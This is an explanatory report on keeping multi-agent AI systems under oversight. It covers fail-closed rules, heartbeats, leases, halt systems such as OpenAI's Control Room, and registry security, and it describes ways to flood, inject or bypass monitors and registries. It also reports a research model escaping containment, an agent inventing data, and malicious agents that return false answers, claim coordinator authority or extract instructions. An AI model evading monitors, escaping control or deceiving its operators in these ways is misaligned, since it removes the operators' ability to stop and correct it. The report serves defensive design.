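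Under a fail-open rule with a 30-second timeout, the paying agent sends the money at 10:00:30. If the claim is honest, the company loses nothing. By noon the desk has paid about 40 refunds, worth $2,400, without a check, and most of them were probably legitimate. But an attacker who caused the outage and also controls the deciding agent would order more and larger refunds than usual. At one payment order a minute, the desk could pay out 120 refunds of $240, or $28,800, before the monitors return.

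Under a fail-closed rule, the refund is delayed. The payment provider drops the order after 60 seconds, so the paying agent has to submit it again after noon. The agent needs a reliable record of what it has already sent, or it may pay twice. The monitors then need less than three minutes to inspect the 40 waiting orders. One such outage delays customers by up to two hours and loses the company some goodwill. An attacker who can repeat the outage every day can keep the desk closed without stealing anything.

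A third rule depends on how easily the company can undo an action. The desk can still look up an order, since that changes nothing, but it holds the bank transfer because the company can't count on getting the money back. In the meantime, the desk can offer store credit, which the company can cancel until the customer spends it.

A rough calculation shows where to draw the line. Let p be the probability that an unchecked action is harmful, H the loss if it is, r the share of that loss the company can recover later, and D the cost of waiting. Going ahead is cheaper when

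p × (1 − r) × H < D

Suppose 1 per cent of claims are fraudulent and a two-hour delay costs the company $1 in goodwill. The expected loss on the $240 transfer is $2.40, so the desk should delay it. If the company can recover 90 per cent of fraudulent store credit, the expected loss on the credit is 24 cents, so the desk can issue it at once.

The estimate of p is the least reliable part of this calculation, because attackers cause outages to get fraudulent claims approved. If half the claims made during an outage were fraudulent, the store credit would have an expected loss of $12, and it should wait too. An operator who can't tell an accidental outage from an attack therefore also needs a limit, such as $500 of unchecked credit a day. A limit per outage would be weaker, because an attacker could reset it by causing another outage.

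*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) argues that agents need more possible answers than allow and deny, and adds six: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and rollback. At the refund desk, replacing the transfer with credit modifies the action, holding the transfer defers it, and cancelling the credit rolls it back. Rollback helps only if somebody discovers the fraud before the customer spends the credit.

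### Layers that must all confirm

Tallam's architecture applies a strict fail-closed rule. Of its five layers, which Tallam calls planes, a reasoning plane decides whether an action is within the agent's authority, and the other four enforce that decision on the network, on identities, on the machines where agents run and on data. An action proceeds only if every plane that applies to it actively does its part, so if any of them does not respond, the action is blocked. Tallam traces the rule to the "fail-safe defaults" in Saltzer and Schroeder's classic list of principles for secure systems.

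The rule makes it harder for an attacker to get an unauthorised action through, but easier to halt the whole system. If each of five planes is available 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all five are available only 99.5 per cent of the time. Daily downtime rises from about a minute and a half to seven minutes. An attacker who wants to halt the system can also target the weakest plane. The rule may add little delay in normal operation, since the policy engine in Tallam's reference implementation reached its decisions in a few microseconds. Tallam argues for the architecture's safety properties but has not formally proved them or tested the full system on a live agent benchmark.

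The drawbacks that failing closed can have when time is short are clearer with robots. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put a separate governance layer between an agent and the robot it controls. The layer must approve each action before it starts, so no new action can start if the layer stops responding. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, it intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions. Other methods that filtered actions in advance did equally well, but they detected nothing once an action was under way, whereas the governance layer had a detection rate of 61.3 per cent. When conditions drifted during an action, it cut unsafe continuation from 100 per cent to 22.2 per cent.

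A robot may already be moving when its overseer goes silent, so it needs a rule for finishing or stopping that movement as well as for refusing new actions. An arm that freezes while holding a heavy part above somebody may be more dangerous than one that finishes the movement. Qin and colleagues note that a blocked message leaves no physical trace, whereas a dropped object or a collision calls for a planned recovery. They cite the older Simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-verified controller can override a more capable but less trusted one. During an outage, such a controller could move the arm to a safe position. For time-critical tasks, designers therefore have to decide in advance what "failing closed" means for each action.

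### Noticing the silence

The usual way to detect an outage is a heartbeat, a short message that a component sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for heartbeats and other status reports. The protocol is at version 0.1, a draft for discussion that no standards body has endorsed. Each agent declares an interval of 1 to 300 seconds, and a status server marks it unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a heartbeat. Monitors and coordinators register and send heartbeats in the same way.

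With a ten-second interval, detection takes 25 seconds, well before the refund desk's payment provider times out. With the longest interval, it takes twelve and a half minutes. Waiting 2.5 intervals allows for one lost heartbeat. If the network loses 1 per cent of heartbeats at random, two in a row will go missing often enough to cause between two and three false outages a day across the desk's three monitors. Waiting 3.5 intervals would reduce this to about one every 39 days, but the server would take ten seconds longer to detect a real outage. False outages do little harm if work resumes with the next heartbeat, but they become a nuisance if a person has to approve every restart.

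A heartbeat shows only that a process is running. One part of the program may keep sending heartbeats after the main work has frozen. Gosmar and colleagues therefore add an optional counter that goes up with each completed step. If a task is in progress and the counter stops rising for a declared time, the server marks the agent as stalled.

A flooded monitor passes both tests because it is still running and inspecting messages, even though its answers may come two hours late. The workers need a time limit on each request to notice the delay. Under the protocol, an agent can report an expired request, and the server shows that report beside the monitor's self-reported healthy status. A task waiting for human approval doesn't count as stalled either, so the desk would need a time limit on the whole task to catch a case that no reviewer ever opens.

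Gosmar and colleagues suggest that when a monitor stops responding, the coordinator should reduce the permissions of the agents that monitor was watching until they are monitored again. At the refund desk, this could mean allowing lookups but blocking payments. However, the desk has only one coordinator, so this response would not work if that coordinator failed.

### Permissions that run out

A lease, which is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it, protects the desk even when the coordinator is down. Suppose the coordinator lets the paying agent make payments for 60 seconds and renews that permission every 15 seconds, so that a couple of lost renewals do no harm. If the coordinator crashes or an attacker cuts the link, the permission expires within a minute without anyone sending a stop order. At one payment a minute, the agent could make one or two more payments before then,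 compared with 1,440 if it had a credential valid for a day.

The payment service has to enforce the expiry, since a compromised agent could ignore it. A short lease also fails closed, so an attacker can stop payments by blocking renewals. Lease lengths can vary by permission, so the right to look up orders might last all day and the right to pay only a minute.

Leases also help with agents that start other agents. For example, an agent that looks up deliveries might create temporary sub-agents to query couriers, and some of these might create their own. If the coordinator shuts down only the original agent, the rest may keep running with nobody waiting for their results. A recursive shutdown stops every descendant too. The coordinator should start by withdrawing the original agent's right to create others, or new ones may appear faster than it can stop them. It then uses a record of which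 agent started which to find and stop the rest. It can treat the whole branch as stopped only when every descendant has either confirmed that it has stopped or lost its permissions.

How quickly a branch stops without being ordered to depends on how its leases are renewed. If each agent gives its sub-agents fresh 60-second leases, it can renew a sub-agent's lease just before its own runs out, so four levels of agents could keep going for up to four minutes after the coordinator fails. If no lease can outlast the one above it, they all stop within 60 seconds. Tallam's architecture has this limit because an agent's authority consists only of the unexpired permissions that every member of its delegation chain holds.

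A recursive shutdown can stop only the agents that the operator has authority over. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from shared environments in which several organisations have agreed on rules. No member of a shared environment can control the whole system alone. If a courier company runs some of the sub-agents, the mail-order company can withdraw their access to its own data, but it needs the courier's cooperation to shut them down.

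Operators can also limit an agent's lifetime. A courier-query agent, for example, might shut down automatically after ten minutes. This limits how long a forgotten or compromised agent can run, but long tasks then need a handover, and if the agent's memory is contaminated, handing it over passes the problem to the successor. Very short-lived agents also can't send heartbeats between calls, because no process is running then. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that a longer-lived component, such as the hosting platform, report on their behalf.

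### Who can lift a quarantine

Under the Agent Status Protocol, an agent marked "unreachable" loses that mark when it sends its next message. It cannot clear restrictions imposed by overseers, because a compromised agent could otherwise declare itself trustworthy again. The protocol ranks the sources of restrictions, with the operator above the guardrail and the guardrail above the agent. Only a source ranked at least as high as the one that imposed a restriction can clear it.

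A monitor reports in the role of guardrail, and a coordinator reports in the role of operator. At the refund desk, a monitor that suspected the deciding agent would place it under review. The coordinator would compare the monitor's report with other alerts and the agent's recent state, then either quarantine the agent or return it to normal. The deciding agent could not lift the review or the quarantine, and the monitor could not lift the quarantine. If the coordinator crashed after quarantining an honest agent by mistake, a human operator would have to release the agent.

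The ranking protects the record of the quarantine, but other components still have to act on that record by refusing the agent's requests and no longer sending it work. The operator can also revoke the credential the agent uses to report its status, so that the server rejects its reports. The agent may still hold a valid credential for the payment service, which the operator has to revoke separately.

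### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, includes a central halt system for research jobs among the company's safeguards. According to OpenAI's more detailed description in *Control Room*, the system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI stops a training job. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. A cache in the permission check can delay the stop by up to 35 seconds,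 and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

The system can stop a job without its cooperation by withholding something the job needs to continue. It also fails closed, so if Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service is restored. The covered jobs include all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, and the company is extending the system to its other research.

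One outage could therefore stop all frontier research at the company. That is probably acceptable for experiments, which can usually wait, but much less so for a service that hospitals or businesses depend on. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking public models offline. Halting a model's output also doesn't undo what the model has already done, and a program it started might keep running unless something else stops it.

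The 35 seconds start at the decision to halt and don't include the time needed to detect a problem. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI got out of a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. A working 35-second halt would have prevented nearly all of that delay, but not the wait of up to 15 minutes for the alert.

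### A halt order under attack

An attacker who expects a halt order has good reason to attack the channel that carries it. At the refund desk, the coordinator has its own link to the registry, so flooding the shared channel would not delay an order to cut off an agent. But if that link fails, the coordinator has no other way to deliver the order. A second route could lead straight to the payment service, with its own credentials and a switch that a person can operate. This second route would help little if it ran through the same network equipment as the first.

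Failing closed doesn't protect against every lost message. Jobs stop if Control Room goes down, but a job keeps its permission if an attacker drops only the stop order on its way to Control Room. The sender therefore needs confirmation that the job has stopped, and a deadline after which it tries another route or calls a person. The confirmation should come from the component that enforces the stop, since a compromised agent could falsely report that it had stopped. Stop orders also need protection against forgery, because a forged one is a denial-of-service attack.

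Under a lease, a job can run only while the monitoring system keeps renewing its permission, so an attacker who blocks the system's messages stops the job. To keep it running, the attacker would have to forge renewals, which is usually harder than dropping a message. The remaining danger is that jobs stop needlessly, which the operator can limit by making short stops easy and long ones harder. At the refund desk, either reviewer might be able to pause payments alone for ten minutes but need a second person's agreement to extend the pause. Regular drills, including some with the main channel switched off, would show whether the pause works and how long it takes.

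## What can an attacker do with one compromised agent?

The damage an attacker can do with one compromised component depends mainly on which component it is and how much the rest of the system lets it do. A compromised component can also be harder to notice than an overseer that has stopped answering, because it still answers on time.

### Routes to compromise

Some agents are hostile from the start. A company that rents agents from outside suppliers can't see which model they run or what instructions they follow. *Achilles Heel of Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated suppliers who cut costs by secretly using a weaker model. When the agent that did the core work in programming tasks was weakened, performance fell by 20, 78 and 79 per cent in three of the systems tested. Weakening any other agent in those systems made no difference. The models are now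 old, but there is no obvious reason why an agent's position in the team should matter less with newer ones.

An attacker can also take over an honest agent while it works, usually by prompt injection. At the refund desk, the two agents that read customers' emails are the most exposed, because anyone can write to them. The other four are exposed indirectly, since they read what those two publish.

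An attacker can compromise an agent through its supply chain before the company installs it. Ditz and colleagues give two examples, poisoned training data and altered model parameters, which can plant a back door for use after deployment. If all six workers run the same altered model, the attacker has compromised all six.

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials doesn't need to tamper with the agent itself, because other components will accept the attacker's messages as the agent's. Stolen logins also let an attacker impersonate oversight staff. Ditz and colleagues expect attackers to seek these logins by phishing or by intercepting a poorly secured remote connection, and they consider it possible that an AI agent could obtain one itself.

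### The refund desk, role by role

A compromised worker can send any message, refuse to work, or delay. Suppose one of the two agents that look up deliveries is compromised and falsely reports that a parcel never arrived. The report contains no injected instruction and looks like hundreds of true ones, so a monitor that only reads messages has nothing to flag. If the two agents share the cases evenly, the compromised one can support about half of the false claims that an accomplice submits. A compromised deciding agent could approve all of them. A compromised paying agent still needs the monitors' approval for each payment, but it can delay legitimate refunds by a few minutes each and continue for a long time before anyone suspects an attack.

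Monitors are exposed because their job is to read untrusted text. An injected email that reaches a worker also reaches all three monitors, and if they are language models, the injection may work on them too. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an oversight agent that maps a system's messages and tool calls as a graph, looks for anomalies and can intervene. The paper's threat model assumes that attackers never compromise this agent, although it has privileged access to the whole system's records and state. Designers often assume this to study detection by itself, but an operator can't rely on it.

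A compromised monitor can fail to report an accomplice or raise false alerts about honest agents. On its own, it can't get an agent quarantined, because the coordinator waits for two monitors to agree, but it can fill the reviewers' queue. To use up the 24 reviews they can do each hour, it needs to send only six more alerts an hour than an honest monitor with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, a difference too small to detect from one hour of alerts.

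A compromised coordinator can do more harm than any compromised monitor, because it can quarantine or release any agent and has no backup. It can shut down the desk by quarantining the paying agent, or overturn the monitors' correct decision by releasing a compromised worker. Leases don't help, because the coordinator can renew them indefinitely.

Tallam accepts that an attacker who controlled the deciding component of the five-plane architecture would control every decision. As a partial remedy, the component follows fixed rules, so an auditor can rerun a recorded case and check whether the rules give the same answer. This reveals a compromise only afterwards, and only if the component can't rewrite the records. Such a check would also be much harder if the coordinator were a language model, because its answers can vary between runs. A compromised registry would be worse, since it could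 undermine the identities that all these checks depend on.

A reviewer's account is valuable to an attacker because it can approve what the software has held back. Ditz and colleagues point out that if someone steals it, the system attributes everything they do to the reviewer. A hardware key makes the theft harder, and the reviewer may notice decisions they never made, but neither protects against a reviewer who logs in properly while acting under a threat or for a bribe. Besides joint approval for large refunds, the desk could assign cases at random, so that this reviewer would see only about half of the attacker's cases.

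### Thirteen attacks on a decentralised system

The refund desk has fixed roles and a coordinator. In a decentralised system with hop-by-hop delegation, each agent does the part of a task it can handle, then passes the rest to another agent of its choice. Whichever agent finishes the work sends the answer to the user. No component can observe the whole process, which makes a compromised agent harder to find.

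Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, measured what one malicious agent can do in such a system. Three of the four also wrote the earlier paper on compromised registries. In their threat model, the agent may be malicious when it joins or compromised later. It can send arbitrary messages and refuse or delay tasks. It sees the user's task, the results that reach it and the skills that other agents advertise. It can't forge another agent's messages, look inside other agents or collude with a second attacker.

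Laws and colleagues tested teams of four agents in AgentNet, an existing decentralised system. Each task required combining facts spread across the team, so no agent could solve it alone. They ran each of 20 tasks five times, picking the malicious agent at random, and used two models. Without an attacker, the proprietary gpt-6.1-sol solved 91 per cent of runs, and the smaller, open-weight Qwen3.8-27B solved 38 per cent.

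| What the malicious agent does | What the figures show | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a false answer | Correct answers lost | 100% | 100% |
| Has an honest agent return a false answer | Correct answers lost | 86% | 91% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | Correct answers lost | 46% | 86% |
| Rewrites the user's task | Correct answers lost | 100% | 100% |
| Alters the record of completed work | Correct answers lost | 43% | 56% |
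| Always delegates to the least capable agent | Input tokens | 3.7× | 1.6× |
| Keeps sending the task out and taking it back | Input tokens | 3.5× | 2.3× |
| Pads the task with useless text | Input tokens | 7.7× | 1.5× |
| Declares itself the coordinator | Input tokens | 5.8× | 4.1× |
| Asks one agent for its past tasks | Information leaked | 94% | 55% |
| Asks every agent for its past tasks | Information leaked | 93% | 55% |
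| Asks an agent which model it runs | Information leaked | 66% | 52% |
| Asks an agent for its standing instructions | Information leaked | 1% | 33% |

These figures cover only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent. With gpt-6.1-sol, that happened in 63 to 74 per cent of runs, depending on the attack. A false answer therefore spoiled about 71 per cent of the tasks the team would otherwise have solved. The figures for lost answers with Qwen3.8-27B probably exaggerate the effect of the attacks, because the model fails most of its runs and would have failed some of these without an attacker.

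The attacks on cost and speed made tasks take up to 2.7 times as long with gpt-6.1-sol and up to 3.2 times as long with Qwen3.8-27B. With gpt-6.1-sol, the team of agents still got 74 to 84 per cent of the answers right, so a user who checked only the answers might not notice the attack. Padding raised costs less with Qwen3.8-27B because Laws and colleagues had to use less of it to fit the model's shorter context window.

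With gpt-6.1-sol, the task took about twelve times as many hops between agents when the malicious agent declared itself the coordinator, because the other agents kept sending their work back to it. Agents under oversight should therefore learn who the coordinator is from the registry and ignore any message in which an agent claims the role.

The more capable model leaked more of its past tasks, mainly because Qwen3.8-27B refused such requests more often. The 94 per cent is a share of the past tasks that an agent had retrieved as relevant to the current one, not of its whole memory.

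### Finding the culprit afterwards

Laws and colleagues also designed a signed record of each task. The user signs the original request, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to work on it. Each agent signs what it did, what it passed on and to whom, and includes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous message. If an agent changes an earlier entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Checking the whole record at every handoff takes negligible time compared with the models' own work.

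This check caught four of the thirteen attacks while the task was still running: rewriting the task, altering the record, padding the task and claiming to be the coordinator. All four change text that the user or another agent has signed. Signatures can't show whether what an agent writes itself is true, so an auditor, also running gpt-6.1-sol, has to judge the content to catch the other nine. It reads the finished record and names the agent it considers malicious.

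Across all thirteen attacks, the auditor blamed the malicious agent 98 per cent of the time, sometimes along with another agent. It did worst with false intermediate results, where it named the right agent in 83 per cent of cases. Overall precision was also 83 per cent, because the auditor can't tell from a failed signature check whether the sender altered the message or the receiver is making a false accusation, so it blames both. Repeated incidents can show which one is malicious. If a malicious agent causes one failure with each of three other agents, it appears in three accusations and each of the others appears in only one.

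These results don't show how often the auditor would accuse an honest agent in ordinary use. It is told that exactly one agent is malicious and must name one even when it finds nothing obvious. Suppose the refund desk audited all 160 refunds in an eight-hour day and an attacker had interfered with two. The auditor would also accuse an agent in each of the other 158. It is better suited to investigating a refund already known to be wrong, and Laws and colleagues intend it for cases in which a user already suspects a problem.

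### Attenuation along a chain

An audit finds the culprit after the harm. Attenuation limits the harm in advance, whether or not anyone has noticed the compromise. Tallam expresses the rule as a formula over the chain of delegations. If K₀ is the set of permissions held by the person at the start of the chain, and K₁ to Kₙ are the sets held at each later step, the last agent may use only

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

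The symbol ∩ means intersection, so K* contains only the permissions that appear in every set. The table shows a chain of three delegations at the refund desk.

| Step | Who receives the task | Permissions at this step | Permissions left in K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Refunds manager | Read orders, read deliveries, refund up to $500, edit customer records | All four |
| 1 | Deciding agent | Read orders, read deliveries, refund up to $250 | Read orders, read deliveries, refund up to $250 |
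| 2 | Lookup agent | Read orders, read deliveries | Read orders, read deliveries |
| 3 | Courier-query agent | Read deliveries | Read deliveries |

An attacker who takes over the courier-query agent can only read deliveries. Even if that agent's account still has permission from another job to edit customer records, the attacker can't use it here, because the lookup agent didn't have that permission to pass on.

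The intersection also protects against confused deputies, agents that use their own authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this, because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority of whoever gives them an instruction. Suppose the compromised lookup agent asks the paying agent for a refund. The paying agent is honest and has the right to pay, but the chain behind the request includes the lookup agent, which doesn't. K* therefore contains no permission to pay, and the system refuses.

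Tallam tested this rule in a reference implementation. Over 5,000 randomly generated chains with up to six steps, the software always computed the correct intersection. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to delegate a permission that the delegating agent did not hold. With 32 policy clauses and chains of one to 16 members, decisions took 5 to 15 microseconds on average, and 99 per cent took less than 20.

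The test shows that the rule adds little overhead and that the software applies it correctly. It doesn't show that a working system would be secure, because Tallam modelled the agents and the enforcement layers instead of connecting real ones. Real attackers would also look for ways around the check, such as a tool that runs without it. The delegating party signs each delegation, so anyone who steals the manager's signing key can issue any delegation the manager could.

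Attenuation also does not stop an agent from misusing permissions it properly holds. A compromised deciding agent can still order one $250 refund after another. The company therefore also needs a limit on total refunds, perhaps $1,500 an hour when the usual total is $1,200, and a person to approve anything above it.

### Checking again at every step

An agent's authority can change while a task is running. Reid and colleagues recommend a new authorisation check before every privileged action, especially after a handover, a delay or a retry. Suppose the deciding agent approves a $240 refund at 10:00, and at 10:05 the manager withdraws the agent's right to approve refunds. If the payment is still queued, a check at the moment of payment will stop it, but a single check at the start of the task would miss the change.

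The check has to use current information. Tallam's chain records the permissions that each party held when it delegated the task, and drops them only when they expire. If the payment service looked only at the chain, it would still find a valid permission at 10:05. The desk could make its delegations expire very quickly, or have the payment service check the registry for recent withdrawals. Checking the registry takes longer than a few microseconds and makes every payment depend on the registry being available.

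A compromised agent might also get around a check that covers only a specific type of action. If the rule requires human approval for a "bank transfer" above $200, the agent might achieve the same result by issuing store credit or sending a free replacement. Tallam proposes requiring approval for every action that uses the same underlying power, in this case the power to give away the company's money or goods, whatever the action is called.

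Separation of duties divides a harmful action between agents, so an attacker who controls only one can't complete it. Agents that read customers' emails should not be allowed to make payments, because they are the easiest targets for prompt injection. Tallam also applies the idea to a sequence of actions by the same agent. An agent may be allowed both to read a confidential file and to write to an outside address, but once it has read the file, it can't write to an outside address for the rest of the session.

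Separation works only if the agents check different things. A paying agent that pays whatever the deciding agent approves adds no protection. If it looks up the order in the order database and confirms that the customer paid at least the amount of the refund, an attacker who controls the deciding agent can no longer get refunds for invented orders. The paying agent should not rely on the customer's email for this check, because the injection that took over the deciding agent may take it over too.

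### QuadSentinel's four-part guard

A compromised agent can still do harm within its permissions, and a guard can look for this while the system runs. *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the guard into four parts so that a language model doesn't have to make the whole decision in one step. Before deployment, a language model translates the written policy into logical rules, which experts can correct. For example, "Do not publish sensitive information" becomes a rule that "the content is sensitive" and "the action publishes the content" may not both be true.

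During operation, the guard intercepts every message and every action:

- The state tracker decides which statements are now true. To save time, it evaluates only those that seem relevant to the message, plus any that the rules require for the tool in use.
- The policy verifier checks by logic whether the true statements break a rule.
- The threat watcher keeps a risk score between 0 and 1 for each agent. A high score leads to more checks and stricter decisions.
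- The referee allows or blocks. A small model decides first, and a stronger one reviews its decisions to block. A blocked agent receives the reason and can correct its action.

The threat watcher calculates each new score as

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × risk of the latest message

If α is 0.8, an agent with a score of 0.1 rises to 0.28 after one message with the maximum risk of 1, and to 0.42 after two. Ten harmless messages then bring it below 0.05. The score therefore responds well to a burst of bad behaviour, but an isolated incident soon has little effect on it, so the operator also needs a longer record.

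Yang and colleagues tested the guard on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks with harmless counterparts. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the guard had an accuracy of 91.5 per cent, a recall of 85.2 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2.3 per cent. These rates are consistent with the guard stopping 150 of the 176 harmful tasks and mistakenly blocking four of the 176 harmless ones. It increased running time by a third and nearly doubled token use.

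Much of this balance comes from the referee's second opinion. With a single referee, the guard stopped every harmful task but also blocked 34.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The second opinion removed nearly all the false alarms but let about 26 harmful tasks through. This trade-off is good where human reviewers are scarce, but perhaps bad for payments that nobody can reverse. A version that used the open-weight model Qwen3 for all four parts, without the second opinion, had a recall of 88.6 per cent and a false-positive rate of 15.9 per cent.

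These figures are limited evidence about compromised agents, because in AgentHarm the harmful request comes from the user and the agents are otherwise honest. Yang and colleagues also counted a task as blocked if the worker's own model refused it. A worker under an attacker's control would not refuse, so recall could be lower.

The design reduces the guard's own exposure to injected text. Its instructions are fixed, untrusted text enters only as values in set fields, and its models give short answers and can't use tools. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't reach the rules and settings, and the guard verifies their integrity when it starts. The policy verifier works by logic, so an injection can't persuade it to ignore a rule. But the verifier relies on the state tracker, which is a language model. If an attacker gets the tracker to classify sensitive content as harmless, the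 verifier will apply its rules correctly and still allow the agent to publish it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this problem remains open.

### Quarantine and what it leaves behind

Quarantining a suspected agent and revoking its credentials stops new harm if the order also interrupts tasks already running, but the agent's earlier messages and files remain in the system.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file named after the list, which the agents then took as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it wasn't real. The operators banned o3 after months of similar inventions. No attacker was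 involved, but the case shows that removing an agent isn't enough, since banning o3 on the first day would have left the file in place.

The coordinator therefore also has to deal with what the agent wrote. If the refund desk discovers a compromise after 30 minutes, the agent has sent about 30 messages at its normal rate, and the other five workers may have read all of them. A monitor can recheck 30 messages in two minutes. Finding out which refunds relied on them takes longer, and is practical only if every record shows which agent produced it and what evidence it used. Until that is done, the desk can hold the payments that depend on the suspect agent's work and let the others continue.

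An attacker can also exploit quarantine. The desk has two agents for reading emails and two for lookups, so it can lose one of either kind and still work, but more slowly. It has only one agent that decides and one that pays, so an attacker who gets either quarantined on false evidence shuts down the desk without having to compromise that agent. A spare for each would help, as would a milder first response, such as letting a suspected deciding agent prepare cases for a person to approve.

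How an operator should restore a quarantined agent depends on how the attacker got in. After a prompt injection, the operator can restart the agent with an empty context, but must also clean its long-term memory, or the injected text may return with the next task. Restarting doesn't help if the model itself has a back door, because the same model loads again. If the attacker stole credentials, the agent may be intact and need only new keys. An operator who can't tell which happened should replace the model, the memory and the keys before returning the agent to service.

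## What if the registry that enforces the rules is compromised?

At the refund desk, a quarantine works only if the registry refuses the worker's requests to contact other agents. An attacker who controls the registry can confirm the coordinator's quarantine order and then ignore it. The desk has no second registry to check against, so the coordinator would keep treating the worker as isolated.

Services that record agents and their owners have already had serious flaws. The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that, at the end of January 2026, anyone on the internet could read and change the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The database held login keys for 1.5 million agents, so an attacker could have impersonated any of them. Moltbook fixed the flaws a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. GitGuardian found that a configuration error at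 a hosting service with its own registry gave access to more than 3,000 tool servers. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the error.

OSV's *CVE-2026-45781*, an entry in a public list of software flaws, describes a flaw in the MCP Registry, a directory of tools for AI agents. The registry queried an outside service to check who owned certain packages. When that service rejected a query because the registry had sent too many, the registry skipped the check, so a publisher could list somebody else's package as their own. For every other kind of package, the registry refused the listing if it couldn't complete the check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) describes a second flaw, of medium severity, that could let one compromised installation of the registry gain the right to publish under a victim's name on another. Newer versions fix both flaws.

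### How SAGA decides who may contact whom

*SAGA* describes in detail how an honest registry, which it calls the Provider, would work. Each person opens an account through an outside identity service, which confirms that the applicant is human. Only people can register agents, so an agent can't enrol copies of itself. For each agent, the owner creates several pairs of cryptographic keys and signs the agent's name, network address and public keys. The registry stores the public keys and the signatures, while the private keys stay with the agent.

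The owner also writes a contact policy, which lists who may contact the agent and gives each of them a budget of one-time keys. A caller needs a new key each time it asks for access. A rule can cover one agent or a group, and if several rules match, the most specific one applies. In the paper's example, every calendar agent at a company has a budget of 10 keys, except Alice's, which has 15.

Suppose the refund desk's deciding agent wants to send payment requests to the paying agent:

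1. The deciding agent asks the registry for access. The registry checks the paying agent's policy and the remaining budget. If both allow contact, it deducts one from the budget and sends back the paying agent's address and a single one-time key.
2. The deciding agent verifies the owner's signatures on the address and the key. It then opens an encrypted connection to the paying agent and presents the key.
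3. Each agent combines a private key of its own with a public key of the other. By a standard method called Diffie-Hellman key exchange, both arrive at the same secret, which nobody else can work out from the public keys.
4. The paying agent creates an access token containing an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the deciding agent's public key. It encrypts the token with the shared secret and sends it over.
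5. The deciding agent attaches the token to each request. The paying agent checks that the token belongs to this caller, is still in date and has requests left.

The registry takes no part in the last step, so it doesn't slow the agents down, and they can keep working through a short outage.

An owner can revoke an agent, or block one caller by setting its budget to −1. The registry then issues no more keys, but a token already in use remains valid until it expires or runs out of requests, unless the receiving agent discards it. If each token covers ten requests, a compromised deciding agent could still ask for ten $240 refunds, or $2,400 in total, after the desk had blocked it. If each token covers one request, it could ask for only one.

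Shorter-lived tokens mean more trips to the registry. If R is the time for a round trip, c the time for the cryptography and Q the number of requests per token, then m requests add a delay of

(R + c) × ⌈m/Q⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. *SAGA* measured c at 7 milliseconds. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the desk's 160 refunds in an eight-hour day would cost 1.7 seconds of waiting at ten requests per token and 17 seconds at one. A refund desk can easily afford the stricter setting, but two agents that exchange thousands of messages an hour may not.

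*SAGA* also tested eight kinds of misbehaving agent. The registry or the receiving agent blocked seven, but the eighth held a valid token and got through until the token expired. A conference presentation of *SAGA* adds formal proofs that an attacker on the network can't fake a registration, impersonate an agent or read the agents' messages. It also lists prompt injection as outside the design's scope.

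All of these results assume that the registry follows the rules, never gives false information, and has records that nobody tampers with. The registry may still try to learn about its users' contacts.

### Six kinds of attack by a dishonest registry

In the earlier of their two papers, Laws and colleagues drop this assumption. They divide the registry into three parts that an attacker might control: a protocol manager that handles requests, an access control engine that decides whether to allow contact, and a database. They built a working version of SAGA with replicated storage and carried out 16 successful attacks on it.

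| Category | What goes wrong | Security property | Attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing entry | A legitimate user can't register or log in | Availability | 2 |
| Removing accountability | A user joins without proof of identity | Integrity | 1 |
| Extracting private data | Login details, email addresses or both leak | Confidentiality | 2 |
| Blocking agent management | A revocation or policy change doesn't take effect | Integrity, availability | 2 |
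| Allowing forbidden contact | An agent reaches another that its owner had closed to it | Integrity | 4 |
| Preventing permitted contact | An agent can't reach another that it needs | Availability | 5 |

Of the 16 attacks, eight mainly violated integrity, six availability and two confidentiality. Seven started in the protocol manager, seven in the database and only two in the access control engine. An attacker doesn't need to control the engine, because a compromised protocol manager can ignore its decisions and a compromised database can give it a false policy.

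Blocked agent management is probably the most dangerous category for an oversight system. The registry falsely confirms to the owner that it has revoked the agent, and nothing on the owner's side shows that the confirmation is false.

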